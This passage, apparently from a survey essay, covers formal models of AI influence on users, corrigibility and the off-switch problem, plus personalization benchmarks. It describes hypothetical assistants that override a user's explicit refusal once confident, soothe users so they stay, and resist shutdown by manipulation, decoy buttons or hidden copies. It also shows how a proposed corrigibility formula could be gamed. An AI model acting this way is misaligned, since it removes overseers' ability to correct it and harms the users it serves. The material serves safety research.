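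As written, though, δ_max limits how large the gap can get, not how fast it grows. Suppose the cap is 5, and Alice's concern for her health is 60 on a scale of 100 and would stay there under the baseline. An assistant could lower her concern to 55 in one evening and keep it there without breaking the cap, but lowering it by one point a month would break the cap in the sixth month. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

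Capping an average causes another problem. If 0 stands for natural Bob and 1 for the conspiracy theorist, a cap of 0.5 on his expected state would allow a policy that tosses a coin and, on heads, converts him for good. His expected state would be 0.5, but he would always end up at either 0 or 1. Both problems have technical fixes, and comparing the full range of outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do, would avoid this one.

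Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some purposes, but they would compare an educational system with a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, because staying close to that path preserves the harm. For Alice, the baseline could be life without an assistant, life with one that never mentions food, or life with a friend who sometimes asks about her diet. Whether a reminder in June uses up any of the budget depends on which baseline is used, so whoever picks it decides much of what counts as influence.

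Even a sensible baseline can't be observed for a single person, because Alice lives through the year only once. The system or an auditor has to predict what she would have come to want without the system. A cap on influence therefore requires a long-range model of the user, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant least wanted AI systems to have. An auditor could reduce this conflict by comparing groups of users who have different versions of the assistant, but that would show only average effects, not the effect on Alice.

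Kanwal and Tran's other limits partly make up for what the formula leaves out. One requires that the person endorse the whole course of events at the end, which on its own would have the same flaw as final reward. Another forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since conspiracy theories are mostly false and a reminder to exercise needn't mislead anyone. This limit only works where someone can reliably establish the facts, and Kanwal and Tran urge caution where the evidence is thin. They don't specify the distance measure, the budget or the baseline, so a developer would have to choose these before implementing the proposal.

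### What the models take for granted

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions move the person between them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains hard even with perfect knowledge. That seems right for the philosophical point, but the assumption also means that the models can't predict how a real assistant will behave. A real assistant has to learn these things from incomplete evidence and may never discover that influencing the person would help it meet its objective.

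The inaction policy is another idealisation. A recommender has to show something, and in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because even silence is a response. If Alice asks whether one burger matters, getting no reply might alarm her.

Cognitive states are also a crude way to describe people. When Alice wants a burger in June, she may have changed her mind about her health, learned that her blood pressure is fine, or skipped lunch. Current methods of learning preferences tend not to distinguish these causes, and a DR-MDP built on their results would treat all three as a change of reward function. The framework also has no direct way to express a preference about one's own future preferences, such as Alice's January rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing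 reward functions to score changes between cognitive states, so that a person could welcome some kinds of influence and reject others.

The examples prove that each objective *can* fail, but not how often or how badly. Bob's one-step change of worldview is an assumption of the model. Experiments are needed to find out how far a chatbot can move people and whether training leads it to try. The formal models may also be too favorable to developers, since they assume that the designer wants only to serve the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that commercial pressure often works against users' well-being. A company that trains its assistant on subscription renewals is using a reward function that doesn't match Alice's in any state of mind.

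## What formal models show about keeping principals in control

In the models of influence described so far, the user has no way to stop the AI. Bob can't switch it off when it starts showing him conspiracy theories, and Derek can't tell his assistant to drop the subject of poetry. Researchers have also built models in which the person can switch off or otherwise correct the AI, to find out when the AI would let them. In the best-known of these models, knowing the user better mostly makes the AI less likely to give way. This may seem surprising, since an AI that knows its user well would know how much the user dislikes being overruled.

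### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a utility function, but only the person knows what it is. An older name for this setup is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Christiano criticised. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates the three principles behind assistance games: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

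Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a small game of this kind, called the off-switch game. The machine is considering an act. It can go ahead, do nothing, or defer, which means proposing the act and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose Alice's assistant is thinking of cancelling her standing order with a burger restaurant. It gives a probability of 0.6 that she would welcome this, which would be worth +10, and otherwise the cancellation is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Alice is a perfect judge of her own interests, the two main options are worth

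Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The user's veto removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so the assistant does better by asking her. It defers without being programmed to obey, because its goal is to satisfy her preferences and she knows more about them than it does.

Now suppose the assistant watches Alice for a year and becomes 99% sure that she would welcome the cancellation. It also learns that she answers such questions wrongly 5% of the time, perhaps because she is tired or misreads the message.

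| Option | 60% sure, Alice never errs | 60% sure, Alice errs 5% of the time | 99% sure, Alice errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 2 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Defer to Alice | 6 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her mistakes alone don't stop the assistant from deferring, as the middle column shows. It overrides her once it has also become confident. If p is its probability that the act is good and e is her error rate, then with equal gains and losses it prefers deferring to acting only when

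1 − p > e

In this model, the system defers to its user for as long as it is more likely to be wrong than she is. A year of observing her makes the system less likely to be wrong but doesn't change how likely she is to be wrong. The system always has reason to defer, or at least no reason not to, only if its user never makes a mistake.

An assistant keeps deferring for longer when the stakes are higher. If an unwelcome cancellation had a value of −100 instead of −10, acting would be worth 8.9 and deferring about 9.4, even at 99% confidence. The assistant would therefore still ask about serious matters after it had stopped asking about dinner. A good human assistant behaves in roughly this way, since few people want to approve every small decision. But the assistant uses its own model of Alice to decide which matters are serious, so an error in that model can also keep it from asking the question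 that would have revealed the error.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a version of these results for machines that learn from a person's stated preferences. The machine always stays under supervision if the person is fully rational, but if the person is rational only within limits, it does so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. A system that produces a single best guess, as standard neural networks do, can't meet that condition because it treats its guess as certain.

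They also find a problem with how companies collect preferences: raters usually have to pick one of two replies, even when they can't rank them. Such a rater may pick one today and the other next week, and a machine that assumes people can rank everything will treat the change as error. In terms of the example, forcing Alice to choose between an evening out and an early night raises her apparent e, which gives the assistant a reason to trust her less. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options would avoid this.

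The argument also assumes that the machine is already trying to satisfy the person's preferences. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that getting an AI to do this is an unsolved problem, and that a request to shut down may not be good evidence about the best action when the players have only partial information.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Critics at MIRI think the loss of deference in the last column is a fundamental flaw in the approach. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents their argument as an attempt to convince CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, that its preferred approach won't work.

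The Arbital page *updated deference* gives the argument in full. Suppose an AI has three candidate theories of what people value, and believes that people know which is correct. It starts acting on one, then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It should conclude that it picked the wrong theory. If the remaining two differ greatly, it should also expect people pursuing the correct one to do better than it would by compromising between the two, so it should let them press the button.

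But the AI has another option, which is to keep running, watch people until it knows which theory is correct, and then pursue that theory itself. Once it has "fully updated" in this way, it has no further use for people's judgement. If it foresees this, it may have a reason to resist now. Suppose Alice's assistant is still only 60% sure about the standing order, but expects a few months of free observation to give it the right answer 99% of the time. Asking her now is worth 5.5 if she errs 5% of the time. Keeping away from the off switch and later acting on its own verdict is worth

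0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 10 = 5.9

The assistant hasn't learned anything yet, and it already does better by avoiding her veto.

Alice may not be able to stop the assistant by saying no, because it treats her refusal only as evidence to weigh against everything else it knows. Suppose it is 99% sure that she would welcome the cancellation, and she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, even after she refuses, the chance that she would welcome it is still 84%. The assistant would then go ahead against her explicit instruction, believing that it was acting for her.

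The Arbital page explains why the obvious ways to limit this updating fail. If designers make the AI believe that it can't learn from watching people, it also loses its reason to defer to people, since deferring only makes sense if what people do reflects the right answer. If they make people's behaviour ambiguous between several theories, whatever people do must be fairly good according to all of them, and a capable AI can probably find something that is better according to all of them. If they give the AI an uncertainty that no observation could resolve, it eventually concludes that it has learned all it can. It then maximises an average over the remaining theories, exactly as if it had a fixed goal.

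The Arbital page accepts the reply that an AI that really knew what people wanted wouldn't need to be stopped. If developers knew how to make its learning reliably end at the right answer, they wouldn't need to limit how fast it learned. The disagreement is over whether the learning would end there. Astral Codex Ten jokes about an AI that people have programmed to optimise their preferences, and which plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and would presumably welcome advice on it. But nothing people do can teach it that they don't want the paperclips, because its designers didn't include that among the possibilities it considers.

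Alice's assistant could go wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose she cares most about making the choice herself, but its designers built it to estimate only how she trades off taste against health. Watching her for longer will make it more certain of that estimate, but it will never learn that she wants to choose for herself.

Another reply is that people change. If the assistant's knowledge of Alice goes out of date, its confidence will fall, and once that confidence drops below 95%, the assistant will start asking again. This should help with real assistants, whose users do change their minds, but it helps less as assistants get better at predicting those changes too.

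Formal models seem to lack a way for the AI to believe that its own reasoning may be flawed in a way that would lead it to the wrong conclusion even after considering all the evidence, including people's attempts to stop it. The Arbital page compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one. No one has turned this idea into a working design.

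An agent in an assistance game must learn its user's preferences, so it needs to find out as much about the user as it can, including how often they make mistakes. Its willingness to accept correction depends on that knowledge being incomplete. A company that adopted this approach while building an ever more detailed profile of each user would therefore weaken its own safeguard.

### Making correction the only goal

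In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024), a researcher at MIRI, proposes that developers train AI systems with corrigibility as their only goal, an approach he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). The agent treats itself as a tool that may have flaws, and works to give its principal the power to find and fix them. Even if it knows everything about its principal, including what they want deep down, it should not pursue those wants unless they direct it to.

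Harms would not combine corrigibility with other top-level goals, such as being ethical or curing diseases, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to protect that goal from correction. The principal can still ask for a cure, and the agent then works on it to carry out the instruction.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, include examples that could teach a language model the difference. In one, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry. The agent notices that some tins are still in date and gives them to a food bank. Potham and Harms mark this as a failure because the agent did something unexpected for a reason of its own, even though the act was kind and might well have pleased the principal. In another example, an agent finds the refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the principal. This counts as a success because the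 principal can easily reopen the door but can't restore spoiled food.

None of this requires the agent to have a short memory. Potham and Harms propose comparing several ways for an agent to store its understanding of the principal, including a long-running conversation, a written description, an external database, and changes to the model's own weights. They would judge each on accuracy, stability, resistance to tampering, and how easily the principal can update it. Alice's assistant could keep her January rule, her receipts and its guesses about her, and use them to interpret her requests, but it couldn't cancel her standing order because of them. This is close to the design that consults a long-term model only when instructed.

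### A measure of power, and how it failed

To make the idea precise, Harms tried to define how much power a person has. Roughly, someone has power if the world goes better by their lights when they act on their own values than when they act on somebody else's:

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v scores outcomes by the person's values, d is the outcome when their order reflects those values, and d′ is the outcome when it reflects other values drawn at random. To isolate the effect of the order, he makes everything else about the person, including their facial expression, reflect the random values in both cases.

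His example is a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. Random orders would give her 13.3, so her power is the difference, about 31. If her servants always brought what she ordered, her power would be about 57.

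Harms then imagines servants who can read the queen's face and always bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders. She gets pizza every night, which is better for her than the earlier arrangements, but her power is zero because her orders no longer affect anything. On this measure, an assistant that predicts Alice perfectly and ignores what she says has taken away all her control, even if she never has cause to complain.

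An agent that maximised power alone might still change the principal's values, so Harms multiplied the agent's contribution to power by a second term:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Empowerment is how much the agent's policy π raises the principal's expected power, compared with a policy π₀ of doing nothing. The similarity term ranges from 0 to 1 and compares the values V that the principal would probably have under the two policies. It serves much the same purpose as Kanwal and Tran's budget for influence.

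Harms said from the start that the formula was surely wrong, and in November 2025 he announced that it was disastrously so. The problem is the minus sign in the definition of power, which makes the score go up when d′ is bad as well as when d is good. The queen's order matches her face in d′ but not in d. An AI that can see both her order and her face could therefore obey her when they don't match and make everything as terrible as possible when they do. This would score extremely well, but it would ruin nearly everything, because real people mostly order what they want.

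An AI that knew only the order couldn't tell the two cases apart, so this failure requires a second source of information about what the person wants. This partly supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that knowledge of people makes a faulty objective worse. Harms considered dropping the negative term, but an AI with the revised objective might respond to an ambiguous order by gathering power, since most possible goals are easier to achieve with more power. He advises discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale.

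Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best target available, though he has become more pessimistic about reaching it. He now thinks Christiano's picture of a broad basin obscures a difficulty, which is that making a system slightly more corrigible might require a large change to it. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, helped persuade him of this. In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), Gillen doubts that attempting CAST would make an early superintelligent AI behave any better. Harms would prefer the world to stop developing more capable AI for now.

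### Which day's instructions count

Harms's formula also had problems if it gave every moment equal weight. An early order would become permanent, so if the principal asked for paperclips on the first day, no number of later orders could erase that request. The agent would also be reluctant to shut down, because the principal's future selves would lose a useful servant. Harms therefore suggested that the agent should care mainly about empowering the principal as they are now. Alice's June order would then override her January rule. The agent might still plan far ahead to carry out an instruction, but it wouldn't serve her future self.

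Harms gives an example about exercise. On Monday, Max wants to be someone who wants to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring this about. According to Harms, a corrigible AI should set aside what Max prefers on Monday and follow the instructions he gives that day, even if his distrust is unjustified. An AI that served his preferences might decide that the distrust was a mistake and change him overnight.

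Harms was replying to Seth Herd, who also works on systems that take direction from people. Herd had understood the proposal to mean that an agent should want whatever its principal wants at each moment. He thought this would deal with manipulation, because people generally don't want to be manipulated. In the exercise case, Max both wants and doesn't want to be changed, so Herd's agent would ask him to clarify.

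Harms answered that an agent that treats instructions as evidence of what someone wants will look for better evidence. He asked whether it should also act on a diary entry, or on desires read directly from the person's brain. If it became confident that it knew better than its principal, it wouldn't stop when told to. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, and Alice's 84% refusal is an instance of it.

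Herd agreed that he didn't want an AI to guess at his wishes more than necessary, so he prefers *instruction-following*, in which the AI works out what an instruction means, checks if it is unsure, then carries it out. He admits that this leaves much of the difficulty with whoever gives the instructions, which could be very bad. But he expects developers to choose it anyway, because people in charge tend to prefer keeping both the power and the responsibility. The two proposals differ more in the assistant's initiative than in what it may know. Herd's agent waits for an instruction, while Harms's also looks for flaws in itself and reports them unasked.

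Neither would cancel Alice's standing order without her permission. In Harms's view, an instruction is part of how the principal controls the agent, so ignoring even one would reduce that control.

### Avoiding manipulation still requires a model of values

One commenter was disappointed by Harms's proposal. Corrigibility had seemed attractive because it would let developers avoid the problem of understanding human values, but an AI can't avoid manipulating people's values without some idea of what those values are and what counts as manipulating them. The commenter thought researchers had made essentially no progress on this in years.

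Harms conceded that under his formula the machine has to learn roughly what people value, since otherwise it couldn't tell which of its actions would disturb those values. He still sees an advantage, because developers don't have to work out human values in advance and build them in if the machine can learn enough about them to avoid disturbing them. The distinction seems fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to keep knowledge of people out of the machine.

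Even a good model of values doesn't determine which changes to allow. The similarity term would discourage an AI from telling its principal about the history of philosophy, because the principal might learn something and change their mind. It would also stop the AI from protecting the principal against other people's manipulation, because the manipulation would have worked without the AI. Harms's partial remedy is to compare the agent's action with doing nothing for just a moment. The baseline is then roughly what the principal values now, so the AI doesn't need to forecast how those values would have developed over several years. This requires much less than the baseline in Kanwal and Tran's proposal, though it could miss slow drift, such as the gradual soothing of Alice over six months.

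Another reader proposed that each instruction should permit a normal amount of influence. A request to teach someone philosophy would permit the influence that ordinary teaching has, but not framing carefully chosen to steer them to one conclusion. Harms liked the idea but gave a counterexample. If a propagandist offered resources to any AI that instils certain values in its user, an AI with a fixed allowance of influence might use it to fulfil a deal with the propagandist and do very little teaching. A limit on the amount of influence therefore also needs a rule about its purpose.

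Because he lacks a definition of manipulation, Harms would train the system on examples. He would start with familiar tasks where people agree on what manipulation looks like, train the system to be passive everywhere else, and then gradually widen the range of tasks. The commenter worried that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that which one the AI learned would be a matter of luck.

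### Why a patient agent resists being switched off

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether a useful agent will leave its off switch alone. He starts from the agent's preferences about outcomes and assumes nothing about what it knows of people. His three theorems suggest that, under some fairly innocuous conditions, such an agent will often interfere with the switch.

An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to get them to press it. Making an agent indifferent between the two is hard. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and can find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer finding more facts when the length of its life is fixed. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and Thornley shows that the agent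 can be indifferent in at most six, so in at least 30 it cares whether someone presses the button.

The theorem most relevant to the optimisation horizon concerns patience, meaning willingness to give up something now for more later. A useful agent should presumably prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If people will shut it down tomorrow unless it spends today preventing this, it can find either 50 facts today and none tomorrow, or none today and 101 tomorrow. Its patience therefore leads it to give up 50 facts today to avoid being shut down.

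The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid being shut down. For example, if it values a fact tomorrow at nine-tenths of a fact today, it will give up as many as 90 facts. If it values tomorrow's facts at a tenth of today's, it will give up only 10, but it will also be useless for any task that takes longer than a day. Thornley concludes that developers have to trade patience against the ability to shut an agent down.

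An assistant that gives weight to Alice's blood pressure next winter, or to her subscription renewals, has a reason to stop her from uninstalling it in March. The theorem doesn't establish how much the assistant would have to give up to stop her, which Thornley regards as the key question for anyone who hopes to make agents safe by making them impatient. Knowledge of the user matters here, because an assistant that knows which arguments work on Alice can persuade her to keep it while giving up very little.

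Developers could also train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that learns not to block someone's path to the button might still use misleading arguments, make threats, set up decoy buttons or hide copies of itself. Even if it learned a general aversion to interfering, an unusually good opportunity might outweigh that aversion.

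### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

The theorems about indifference and patience assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it either ranks any two options or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping this assumption. He points out that people's preferences often have gaps. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. This would be impossible if their preferences came from assigning each option a numerical value.

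His agents have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition called POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"). They prefer a better life to a worse one of the same length, but they have no preference between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either is.

To show that this works even when training has gone badly wrong, he considers an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow people to shut it down, or spend some resources on resisting, which costs it one paperclip and makes an early shutdown much less likely:

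| Option | If people shut it down early | If people shut it down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the average number of paperclips each option yields and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip for both lengths, so this agent allows it. The agent treats its chances of surviving as something it can't affect.

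Of all these proposals, this one requires the least knowledge of people. Whether an act counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people want. If Alice keeps an assistant running, it has resisted shutdown if it manipulated her into keeping it, but not if she keeps it because it serves her well. An agent trained not to resist has to understand that difference, but an agent that is neutral about how long it runs doesn't. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train because it is simpler. His method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time, and he and his colleagues have found that it works in simple agents. Developers could still let the agent model its user in great detail so that it is useful.

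However, Thornley's proof covers only cases in which resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off for any given length of its life. The assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health isn't such a case. Soothing her raises her satisfaction today and also makes her less likely to leave. It scores well whether she stays for a week or a year, so the agent would do it even if it didn't care about its own survival. The proposal also deals only with shutdown, so it doesn't make an assistant delete a wrong belief about Alice or help her notice that it has one.

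Hudson adds that an agent that ignores how likely each possible lifespan is may give a lot of weight to very unlikely cases. This could make it perform badly or even be harder to correct.

Benavoli and colleagues instead give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over everything else, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for ignoring it. The agent needs to know whether its principal gave the instruction, but not why. An ordinary utility function can't represent this kind of priority, and they acknowledge that a system would have difficulty learning it from data about people's choices.

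### Long foresight with a one-step goal

A myopic agent has little reason to protect itself, because being switched off tomorrow doesn't affect its goal for today. But it also tends to perform worse on anything that requires planning. Researchers have tested training methods that recover part of this loss. Hudson wants to avoid it altogether with a "corrigibility transformation", which converts a developer's existing goal, however long its horizon, into a one-step goal that leads to the same actions without the resistance to correction.

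He begins by giving the agent a free way to reject corrections. This sounds like the wrong thing to do, but an agent that can ignore the off switch at no cost has no reason to spend anything on disabling it. All its resistance is now in a single yes-or-no choice. The reward then removes the incentive to use that choice:

R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ if i = accept

R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, reject) if i = reject

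Q is the total future reward, under the original goal, that the agent predicts from taking action a in state s while rejecting corrections. The agent receives this amount immediately whether or not it accepts corrections, and receives a small bonus δ if it accepts them.

Suppose an agent gains 10 from completing an act and loses 1 if it disables the off switch first. There is a 60% chance that someone will want to stop it, in which case it gets nothing. Let δ be 0.1.

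| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act, rejecting corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Act, accepting corrections | 4 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, rejecting corrections | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accepting corrections | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best to act and ignore any attempt to stop it, whereas under the transformed goal it does best to act but stop if asked. Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't include avoiding correction for its own sake. Until someone sends a correction, the agent does as well as it would have with the original goal, as long as the world responds to it in the same way.

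He tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to reach a target by crossing tiles that might shut it down, some legitimately and some not. It was meant to disable only the illegitimate ones. Agents with transformed goals usually did so, and agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second world, the agent picked fruit and could trigger a legitimate change to its goal. The transformed goal again came closest to the intended behaviour, though giving the agent a large reward for accepting the change worked nearly as well. These tests don't show whether the method would work in a language model. The model's developers would also have to build a rejection channel that the agent can use without penalty, and make sure that disrupting the legitimate channel always carries a penalty.

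Harms objects to adding corrigibility to some other goal. He argues that the two aims always compete, because an agent that makes paperclips, for example, could have used that time and computing power to look for its own flaws and explain them. Hudson's definition is narrower. It treats an agent that reliably accepts correction as corrigible enough, and useful self-criticism as a separate feature that developers can ask for. His agent doesn't have to keep its principal informed unless the original goal includes doing so.

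The transformed agent also needs to know its user as well as the original did. Its horizon is formally a single step, but the reward for that step includes a prediction of everything that follows, much as AlphaZero considers the rest of the game when it chooses a move. If the original goal was Alice's well-being over the next year, the agent must still predict her year. If the goal was her satisfaction, the transformed agent will soothe her just as the original would have, because soothing her raises Q. It would stop as soon as she or the company told it to. But once soothed, Alice is content and sees nothing to correct, so someone else would have to notice the problem.

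## Experiments on what long-term user models add to usefulness

Christiano concedes that an assistant serving only short-term preferences has no more foresight than its user. To measure how much this limit would reduce usefulness in practice, researchers could compare how well the same assistant serves people with and without a long-term model of them, but few have done this. Far more of the research tests whether language models can use a long history at all. That research is also relevant, because the limit would make little difference to usefulness if assistants can't yet do much with that history.

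### Following a preference over a long history

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark built around 100 invented users. Each has a biography, ten preferences, and three more that can be inferred from those ten. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want eco-friendly cleaning products too. A language model wrote the users' conversations, in which they state a preference outright, mention it in passing, imply it through tone, or reveal it gradually over several conversations about their experiences. Unrelated conversations pad the history to as much as 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

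In three separate tasks, the tested models choose the best of four answers, judge whether a single answer suits the user, and write their own answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the written answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the user's preference, fit with that preference, and usefulness.

Multiple choice was too easy. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong answers tend to contain it, so the right one stands out even to a model with no information about the user. The written task separated the models more clearly, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did much better than the other five. Their scores fell as users expressed preferences less directly and as the history grew. They also fell when the padding came after the preference instead of around it, at the same total length. Preferences that the models had to infer were even harder.

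Much of the problem was that models didn't use the information they had. Adding one sentence to remind the GPT-5 models to consider the user's past preferences helped them about as much as worked examples or retrieval (searching the history for relevant passages). Retrieval helped most when the history was too long for a model to handle well. Guo and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences between models mean little.

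### When the user has changed

A RealPref user's preferences stay the same once formed, so a model mostly needs to find the right passage. Real users' preferences change, and users don't always say so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect these changes.

Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so the software first decides what a simulated user prefers and when that changes, then has language models write six months of conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, and when it does, two to five related preferences change together. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, although later conversations may reveal them.

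In one case, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia goes through a breakup in September and likes to be comforted with stories. By November, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, just before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model has to choose between five replies, including an uplifting story, which she would have wanted in September, and a three-step plan, which is the correct answer.

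The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, each with a history about as long as a 400-page book. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. That removed about nine-tenths of the candidates and left many questions on which the obvious answer is wrong. When only three of the five models had to fail, the average rose by about 12 points.

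When models answered wrongly, they chose a preference the user had since dropped 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. All 25 models were above 25%. All were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points. The pattern is consistent across models but small, and it depends on which model wrote the histories. The old preference accounted for 38.2% of wrong answers in histories written by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% and 24.6% in those written by two other models, which is close to chance.

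In a control condition, the models answer within two weeks of the user's last mention of a preference, instead of after at least 30 days. (Li and colleagues call this the short-horizon condition, but "horizon" here refers to the age of the evidence, not to how far ahead a system optimises.) Accuracy on unchanged preferences rose from 28.9% with the o3 histories to 31.4%. Accuracy on changed preferences stayed at about 26%, and the share of wrong answers that gave the old preference rose to 47.7%.

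Remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are therefore different abilities. A further test on 200 questions, with two newer models, shows this more directly:

| What the model works from | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |
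| The relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant didn't help, so the models were failing to draw the conclusion from the evidence, not failing to find the evidence. Telling them the conclusion helped a lot, though GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong.

The third row matters most for current products, because their memory consists largely of notes. Both models did worse when working from their own notes, even though they were told to record any preference that had changed and why. Retrieval also did badly, although it had worked well on RealPref. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% on changed preferences when it saw only ten selected messages. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event slightly less often than a random draw would have. If Alice mentions in April that her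 doctor is pleased with her blood pressure, a search for what she likes to eat may well miss that remark and return the January rule.

The sentence that raised the scores is roughly what Alice would say if her assistant asked whether the rule still applied. For preferences that change, asking the user may therefore recover more than a richer profile would, and it requires no long-range inference.

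### What simulated users leave out

Li and colleagues based the rate of change on a survey of 160 people, who answered seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, the survey asked about an event the person had planned and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of those preferences had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of two points, the figure was 45.7%. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the events, since people can rate the same thing differently two weeks later. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

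The surveys helped set how often simulated users' preferences change and by how much, but a language model chose the new preferences. To check those choices, three annotators answered 60 questions that showed the old preference and the life event, and a majority picked the intended new preference 87% of the time. This shows that the changes are plausible, but a real person may react to a fire or a promotion in an unusual way, and a good model of that person would have to predict that reaction. The simulated conversations also lean heavily towards emotional support, storytelling and romance, so the results may not apply to an assistant that people use for work.

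Synthetic histories can also make users' traits look easier to infer than they are. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list users' lasting traits from real chat logs and from three synthetic datasets. Annotators judged an additional 22% of the traits from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong. In over half of the doubtful cases the model had generalised too far, for instance by inferring from one translation request that someone was learning French. In others it treated details of the task as facts about the user, for instance by inferring five years in marketing from a fictional cover letter.

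*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that real users of a personalised research tool found errors that language models acting as judges had missed.

### Stored facts

The best evidence on storing more about real users comes from *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), in which 40 people talked to a diary companion called Luke over four months. *MemUse* randomly assigned each of 1,872 sessions to one of seven kinds of memory, ranging from only a summary of past conversations to the summary plus every earlier message.

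On standard memory tests, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history. But users' average satisfaction ratings differed from the summary-only average by less than 0.06 standard deviations for every kind of memory. Users rated the full history very slightly lower than the summary alone, and it required 22 times as much input text.

One reason is that Luke rarely used the information it had. Given the full history, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about past conversations correctly, but when users alluded to those conversations, its replies mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. Another reason is that only about one user message in 73 clearly referred to memory. In 48 sessions where users did bring up the past, they were about half a standard deviation happier when Luke picked up the reference, though this is a correlation in a small sample. In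 eight sessions Luke raised an old topic at a bad moment, and ratings were lower by a similar amount.

Every version of Luke had a summary, so the experiment can't show how much memory helps compared with having none. *M2HRI* (2026), a small robot study, does make that comparison. Long-term memory raised ratings of the robots' recall by about 2.5 points, their awareness of preferences by 2.7, and how natural the interaction felt by 1. These ratings show that people noticed the memory, but not that the robots served them better.

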